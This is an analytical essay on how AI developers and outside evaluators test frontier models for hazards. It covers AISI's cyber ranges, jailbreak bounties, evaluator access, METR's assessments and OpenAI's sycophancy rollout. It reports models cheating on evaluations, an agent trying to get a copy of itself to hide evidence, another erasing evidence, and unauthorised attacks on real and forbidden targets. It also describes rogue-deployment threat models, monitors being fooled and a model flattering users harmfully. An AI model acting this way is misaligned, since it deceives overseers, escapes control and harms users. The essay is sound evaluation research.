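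For the cyberattack category, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute used to adapt public hacking puzzles, but found them too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. It designed the ranges to answer questions from its risk modelling, so the threat model shapes the network. AISI describes its earlier ranges as sequences of vulnerabilities that experts had arranged, starting after an attacker has gained access. These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

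The result also depends on how long the model is allowed to keep trying. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it allowed 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so a model that fails a task may only have run out of tokens.

### A bounty with five questions

Bounties bring in many more people than a contract with a few specialists, which ought to make unexpected findings more likely, but participants look for what the bounty pays for. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological safety questions. The offer covered only that model in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran for about three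 months. Participants had to apply and be approved, have experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity, and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

This is about as narrow as red-teaming gets, because OpenAI had chosen the hazard category, the questions, the model and the product in advance and left open only the wording of the attack. A winning entry would be a new way to trigger a listed hazard. Someone who discovered that the model was dangerous in another way would earn nothing for it under these terms, and the non-disclosure agreement might make it harder to tell anyone else.

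OpenAI limits the test to five fixed questions so that it can judge every entry by the same standard and avoid arguments about what deserves the money. The results are also useful because a jailbreak that works on all five questions will probably work on others. Anthropic runs a similar scheme, paying up to $35,000 for new techniques that get its model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. If nobody wins, that is modest evidence that the safeguards on those questions are strong, but not that they were the right questions.

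OpenAI also has a broader safety bounty, mostly for cases in which AI agents cause material harm. It accepts reports of other harm to users if they include a way to fix the problem. Such a fix usually exists for a mistake in an agent's permissions but not for emotional dependence. OpenAI also requires the problem to recur at least half the time. The post calls this far too strict because a rare failure can still do great damage. By the post's count, the programme had rewarded six reports since July 2025. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that the systems are fairly robust, but few people may have tried, or OpenAI may have rejected good reports.

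Google's programme is slightly more flexible, because Google can reward other security or abuse problems at its discretion. It excludes false statements by the model and jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content.

### From the Critical threshold to a simulated network

OpenAI's work on cyberattacks shows the whole sequence from category to test result. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

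In an August 2026 notice, OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert judgement. It also promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. It planned to restrict the most advanced cyber abilities, at first giving only a group of testers access.

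To reach that conclusion, OpenAI had to turn words such as "many" and "hardened" into tasks. Its specialists had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then realised this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to break into the official release. The operating system took less than 12 hours.

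Two targets are not "many", so outside evidence mattered. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the challenges rated Hard rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, but neither model solved any rated Elite, the top group. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, which seems reasonable when the evidence is mixed and the possible harm is large.

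AISI published a further test on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the institute's earlier ranges, this one had strong security controls and no planted way in. The models' only objective was to obtain an administrator's credential for the research part of the network. They worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards off.

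GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

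The task closely matches the second route to Critical, since the models had a well-defended target and little more than a goal. But it was easier than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but not whether they could gain one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

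Other features made the network easier to attack than a real one might be. It had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and one standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

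For GPT-6 Astra, all this happened three months after release, so the test could support OpenAI's rating but could not inform the decision to release the model.

### What the network test could reveal about other dangers

Zero Energy gave the models more room to do something unexpected than a question set does. AISI checked whether they had obtained the credential, not how, so they could exploit a mistake that the designers had overlooked. They also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Within a listed category, a test that sets a goal and lets the model choose the route can evidently reveal new pathways.

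The test network had no real users, so a model could not try to deceive employees, which is a common way to break into a company. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* adds that the test ended once a model obtained the credential, so AISI did not find out whether the models could go on to steal data or damage the systems.

A cyber test can also reveal hazards it wasn't designed to look for if the agents have enough freedom and someone examines what they did. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which were meant to measure what the models could do. In a routine cyber test, it also discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

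Zero Energy was less likely to produce a discovery like that because AISI ran it with the internet off, so the agents had no outsiders to contact. That was a sensible precaution, but it removed one of the places where unexpected behaviour had shown up before. The models were also told to attack, so their success is not evidence that they would attack without permission. AISI studies that separately. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software other people depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

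Testing in Zero Energy could not reveal harms to ordinary users, because nobody in it was lonely, ill or confused. A model that encouraged delusions could have obtained the credential as quickly as one that did not.

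## How much time and access testers get

AISI's Zero Energy results came too late to affect the release of GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers usually get between a few days and three weeks with a model before its release. The developer also decides which checkpoint (a version of the model saved at some point in training) they get and whether they can read the model's reasoning, the working text it writes before it answers.

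### How long recent engagements lasted

Developers often don't publish how long an outside evaluation took, and when they do, the evaluator may give a different figure. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR reported three weeks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports with an AI model's help. METR may have counted its analysis as well as its days of access.

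| Evaluator and model | Time | Versions of the model | Access to reasoning | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 15 days, or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | Apparently none | OpenAI; miclchen |
| METR on GPT-5 (July and August 2025) | Three weeks | First checkpoint on 10 July | Yes | miclchen, quoting METR |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, the second of them final | Yes, for some tests | METR |
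| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Eight days | Two pre-release checkpoints, with the filter on biological content off | Not stated | SecureBio |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Not stated | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Yes | METR |

Testers now have better access to models' reasoning. METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was underperforming on purpose, but OpenAI acknowledges in its card that outputs might not reveal such behaviour. For GPT-5, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the model's reasoning. This review helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it exposed many cases of cheating.

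The time allowed has not grown in the same way. By miclchen's count, AISI had eight days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic described the arrangements for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as "fairly short notice". These are only the cases with published durations, so they may not be typical. OpenAI's broad 2024 campaign for GPT-4o gave red-teamers access about two and a half months before release.

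Testers can't always use all the days they have. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and a second on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it said that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Except for those from the early checkpoint, all the results in the published report were produced after the bug notice.

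### What the EU Code expects

Under the EU's Code of Practice, evaluation teams should have time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 applies the same terms to independent external evaluators. A company that signs the Code must use such evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched early and found nobody qualified.

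METR's three weeks on GPT-5 come to 15 business days, and SecureBio's eight days on GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays. Both periods are shorter than 20 business days, or four weeks. GPT-5 testing came closest because OpenAI supplied the first checkpoint exactly four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the release.

The Code's figure is an example, so a shorter engagement doesn't automatically violate the Code. The right length depends on the risk and on how new the method is. A team repeating familiar tests on a slightly better model may need less time, but a team trying a new method needs the time for design and debugging that the Code describes.

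Under the Code, testers should also have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not store or analyse an external evaluator's test runs without permission. A developer that keeps the inputs could learn the evaluator's private tests. OpenAI let METR read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but without zero data retention, the usual promise not to keep inputs and outputs. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and said it hoped to cover all its main tests in future.

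All of these terms apply to an evaluation of a particular systemic risk. The evaluators must have expertise in that risk, and the developer can choose the tests and information to suit it. A developer could therefore give its biology testers the full 20 days without giving anyone time to look for other risks.

### Three levels of access

The Code does not define "adequate" access, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. Each combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

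| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to several versions, including a helpful-only model; read the reasoning; turn safety filters on and off | The system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), topics in the training data, the safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
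| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data, and see how probable it finds each possible next word | Also how the internal tests worked, and the settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

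Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a large jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the results. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code. By that standard, every engagement in the first table with a published length was too short, even where testers could use several versions of the model and read its reasoning.

Deeper access can reveal behaviour that prompting misses. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester rephrases it, then comply after a little extra training. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of openly available models in which methods that use a model's internals uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had not. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such methods on a closed commercial model.

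The information may matter more than access to internals for finding an unlisted hazard. A tester usually needs some idea of what to look for when searching a model's internal calculations. By reading the company's red-teaming transcripts, however, a tester might notice a problem that its staff had seen but had no name for. AL3 includes those transcripts, but none of the levels specifies who chooses what to test. The proposal covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so it assumes that someone has already chosen the capability.

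### Why developers limit access

Some limits on access protect the model and its safeguards. A tester who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to bypass the safeguards, and the tester's notes would help an attacker if they leaked. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, which are trade secrets. Evaluators also tend to work with several rival companies and could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

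Evaluators take these concerns seriously. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information, including its relationships with companies, into six levels of confidentiality, but this doesn't remove the risk. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Security is a good reason to restrict the access in AL3, but it does little to explain short engagements. A tester who has prompted a model through the developer's servers for three weeks will learn few extra secrets in the fourth. A better explanation is that longer evaluations can delay a launch and take up the time of employees, who have to supervise the work, answer questions and fix faulty access. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the testers' version no longer resembles the one the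 public gets.

Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of this by keeping the model on their own servers, using non-disclosure agreements and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators. They think AL2 is already feasible. A developer could also let outside testers start on an early checkpoint and leave a few days for repeating the important tests on the final version, although that works badly if the final version has a bug.

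More time would not help much without enough staff to use it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. A lack of money doesn't seem to be the reason, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

### Where fifteen days go

A short engagement favours listed hazards because testers have to finish the agreed work first. Suppose an evaluator has 15 working days to test a model for help with biological weapons. It spends three days setting up, seven running the required tests and three writing the report. These figures are invented, but they show how little is left over:

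| Length of engagement | Set-up, required tests and reporting | Left for anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 working days | 13 days | None, and the evaluator must cut three days of planned work |
| 15 working days | 13 days | 2 days |
| 20 working days | 13 days | 7 days |

In the 15-day case, a bug that forces the evaluator to repeat two days of tests uses up all the free time. Extending the engagement to 20 days increases the free time from two days to seven, provided that nobody fills the extra five days with more required tests. Using the added time for more runs would also improve the chance of seeing rare behaviour.

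In two days, a tester can notice odd behavior but can seldom find out whether it matters. Suppose the biologist sees the model agree too readily with a user's strange beliefs. To investigate, the team would need realistic long conversations, a way to score the replies and probably a psychiatrist. The equivalent preparation for the virology questions was finished before the engagement began. Charnock and colleagues similarly find that in real evaluations lasting three weeks or less, testers usually rely on existing tools because they can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests.

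Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, according to the system card, as quoted by miclchen. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo was looking for deception, a subject it knew well. Developing a method for an unfamiliar hazard would presumably have taken longer.

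Evaluators also narrow their own scope. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concentrated on two threat models: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that survives and gathers resources without human help. It did not assess alignment, misuse, CBRN, persuasion or effects on society. It also dropped most of its work on sabotage inside AI companies, which it had covered for GPT-5, partly because a convincing answer might require much deeper engagement with the developer.

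Dividing the work among several evaluators doesn't necessarily fill the gaps. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had METR test autonomy, Apollo test deception and a company called Pattern Labs test cyberattack capabilities. The American and British government institutes tested cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one also looked at chemistry, autonomy and safeguards. This overlap is useful for checking results, but an extra team free to choose what to test would have added more coverage. Such a team could work at the same time as the others, so it would require more staff but wouldn't delay the release.

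### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR more access and information than it did for o3. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the railfree version, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to running it in Codex. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and described incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

The main measurement still failed. METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. METR did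 not consider any of these figures reliable.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model was being tested.

The incident reports contained information that the tests could not provide, including accounts of the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because worse tendencies might be caught too. It also warned that a later model might appear better behaved only because it had learned to avoid detection, and that no ordinary test before release could rule this out. METR's own testing still focused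 on what Sol could do rather than what it was inclined to do.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public account. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The same terms had applied to the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the GPT-5 evaluation, Sato of METR listed the redactions, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of OpenAI's assurances, and said they had not affected the conclusions.

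These terms could matter more for an unexpected finding. If a tester learned of an unlisted hazard from confidential incident reports, OpenAI could keep it from the public, and outsiders might have no published test from which to work it out.

### Assessments outside the release schedule

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was not tied to the release of any model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR thinks a company could repeat such an assessment periodically. This would address a weakness of testing before release, which can happen after a model has already caused harm inside the company.

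METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes one of the incidents, in which an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence.

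As part of the same work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. The test examined the company's defences, so someone who could only send prompts to a model could not have run it.

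Wider access therefore let METR ask a broader range of questions, though within one hazard category. It could ask whether a company would notice a dangerous agent, as well as whether the agent was capable of harm. Some of its tasks were open-ended, including one about how to mimic sunlight, but its main findings all concern loss of control. The assessment was not designed to find a chatbot that harmed lonely users, even if the company had records of the harm.

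A longer, more detailed study by METR later in 2026 examined whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating and how much of that was due to AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed internal data covering about 11 weeks, interviewed Anthropic's staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that the study covered three recent unreleased models and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

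METR spent eleven weeks, nearly three times the Code's 20 business days, on automated research, which was already on Anthropic's list. The depth of this work also made the results harder to publish, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk". Those redactions were a more serious limit than the ones for GPT-5, which METR said did not change its conclusions.

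METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers keep working with METR on internal incidents, whether agents could escape detection, and the acceleration of research. This focus is sensible because METR specialises in loss of control, but other specialists would need similar access to investigate other harms.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, might be more likely to find problems they hadn't planned to test for. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic intends to give them access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. An evaluator could then hear about a worrying pattern from a colleague in customer support without having designed a test for it. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over which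 risks outsiders investigate and what they publish. Anthropic says the standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, so it is unclear whether an evaluator who heard about such a pattern would be free to investigate it.

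## What happens to a finding that fits no category

When a tester reports something that fits no category, the developer's staff decide what to do about it. Suppose a biologist testing for weapons risks reports that the model encouraged a user's delusions. The staff receive this report along with many others, most of them about biology, and have to decide whether it describes a safety problem, a flaw in the product or nothing important.

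### The sorting step

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI sorts examples at the end of a red-teaming campaign. Staff ask whether an existing policy covers the example and, if so, whether the model violated it. If no policy applies, they must decide whether to write one or change how they want the model to behave. OpenAI's policies draw on sources such as the company's usage rules and Model Spec.

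An unlisted hazard can enter a developer's rules when the developer sets a standard for it. OpenAI did this after testers found that GPT-4o could imitate voices. It required the assistant to keep to its preset voices, then built safeguards and a test to detect any departure from them.

Other findings lead only to a note in the system card. During internal testing, OpenAI noticed its agents communicating with other agents that the same user was running in Codex. The GPT-6 Astra card notes this in a passage on unintended communication between agents, but none of the measurements in that passage capture it. OpenAI says it will keep developing such tests.

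Staff can also decide that a finding needs no action. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.868 for handling hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, so the model had not violated them. OpenAI had to explain the result because the score appeared in a published table. A system card need not mention a tester's odd remark that staff dismissed, so outsiders can't tell how often staff dismiss such remarks.

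Ahmad and colleagues don't say which staff make these decisions. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence for the tracked categories, but they name no such body for other findings. They acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is safe, but describe no way for a tester to appeal. They conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers.

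The sorting questions also suit some findings better than others. It is easier to check a recipe for a poison against a policy than to check a long conversation in which no single reply breaks a rule.

### Results that can block a release

Even a clear violation may not delay a model's release if it falls outside the categories that can block a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) distinguishes tests that could block a launch from tests that the company mostly used to track progress. The blocking tests mainly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but seldom treated the results as a reason to stop a launch. Harm to an ordinary user with no attacker involved was therefore less likely to block a release, although OpenAI did check how its models answered questions about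 suicide and health.

A bad result on a well-established safety test doesn't always stop a release either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster of the two main GPT-5 models did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Staff read the sexual outputs and judged them low severity, and OpenAI released the model and promised improvements. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 Instant, though its system card reports statistically significant drops from the previous model, from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on sexual content.

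These drops may look worse than they were, because OpenAI builds the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and its products have further safeguards. But outsiders can't tell how bad a score would have to be to stop a launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the internal benchmarks it uses to decide when to release a model. A tester's remark is easier to set aside when it concerns a problem that, unlike the categories in these examples, has no policy or test.

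### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published a detailed account of the failure on 2 May.

The problem began in training. OpenAI improves a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, staff added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. They also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes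 prefer an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI had several stages of review that might have caught this:

| Stage | What OpenAI looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of quality | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks by expert staff | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
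| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| Tests for severe risks, and red-teaming | Known and new dangers in frontier models or risky new products | OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran these |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

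OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so it may not have red-teamed this update at all. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

The hands-on checks, which staff called "vibe checks", were the most open-ended stage. Experienced model designers spent time with each new version and used their own judgement. They knew the Model Spec, which prohibits sycophancy, and people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. But OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during these checks, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

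Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these remarks. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users soon complained. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. According to Georgetown Law, it also endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.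 OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of exposure mattered.

The A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' concern. Many people enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can do well when users rate its answers. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. The company treated the favourable result as a reason to launch, but sycophancy could have produced it.

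### Was the warning too vague?

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if all it had was a remark that the model felt slightly off. Such a remark doesn't identify a fault or show how common it is or what to change. Someone probably dislikes the tone of every update, so a company that waited for everyone to like it would release very few. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers made similar remarks about updates that turned out well, so hindsight may make this warning seem clearer than it was.

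The New York Times investigation weakens that defence. Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said that the new version felt off, complaining that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

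The article places this channel before the decision to launch, though it gives no date. If that order is right, staff had already named the problem when OpenAI decided to launch. OpenAI could still be correct that nobody flagged sycophancy in the formal hands-on testing. But the staff warning would have been clearer than "slightly off" suggests, and the process would have failed either to get it to the people who made the decision or to get them to act on it.

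Even a vague warning could have justified a short delay. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written similar prompts and compared the new version's answers with the old one's. It describes only two options, launching the update or withholding it because of subjective remarks alone. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to public datasets on the subject. The test and datasets might have missed this particular kind of flattery, but a simple comparison would have been little trouble compared with a failed launch.

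In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and the A/B test overrule the hands-on checks. That seems right, but trusting the testers more would not have solved everything. Sycophancy was not hard to classify under the sorting rules that Ahmad and colleagues describe, because the Model Spec already covered it. OpenAI had a policy but no test to measure violations of it, and no rule that suspected violations had to be resolved before launch.

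### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block a launch over these issues based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first explanation, it had said it would change how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

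These promises address the failure well, but outsiders can check only some of them. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. It also asked who had approved the update and what standard the update had to meet.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

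By August, OpenAI had a test for sycophancy. It scored GPT-5's replies in conversations that resembled real use, with lower scores being better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common from the faster model than from GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

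These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery the scoring system detects and keep the kinds it misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the release, argues that training against one specific misbehaviour won't work in the long term and may only make it subtler. The results from real traffic are somewhat reassuring because those conversations were not part of a fixed test, but they could miss the same kinds of flattery if OpenAI scored them in a similar way.

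Since then, OpenAI has largely stopped publishing results on sycophancy. The GPT-5.5 card has no section on it, and neither the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) nor the alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra card include a separate score for it. OpenAI may still run such a test internally, but outsiders can't see whether newer models have become more or less sycophantic.

OpenAI does publish results for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests in October 2025 for unhealthy emotional dependence and for mental health, and later cards report longer, simulated conversations on both subjects. These tests cover some of the harm that sycophancy can do, but a model that praised a terrible business plan without making its user dependent could still pass them.

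The August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 was a good test of whether OpenAI had changed how it weighs conflicting evidence. OpenAI found that the new Sol model did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm than the model it replaced. But an online experiment with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate why the results differed.

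As in April 2025, the company let favourable data from users outweigh a warning. This time the data were much more relevant, because the company had looked for harmful replies as well as signs that users were pleased. But OpenAI had said in the GPT-5 card that emotional distress was hard to measure, partly because such conversations seemed to be rare. An online experiment could miss a modest increase in rare replies, even if each one was serious.

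### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has made clearer changes to how it handles misbehaviour by agents. After its models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, it introduced alignment tests that could block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes these tests as part of its stricter controls on Astra and similar models. The company also went from tracking 6 kinds of misalignment to tracking 11.

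By early September, OpenAI had turned that unexpected incident, a break-in at a real company, into a new, repeatable test. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A worrying alignment result could still end up as a note in the system card. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cyber challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, the model made out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. AISI could not tell how much of this behaviour was due to the model suspecting it was in a simulation. OpenAI reported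 the finding and released the model. The low rate under clear instructions supports the decision to release it, but people often give agents unclear instructions.

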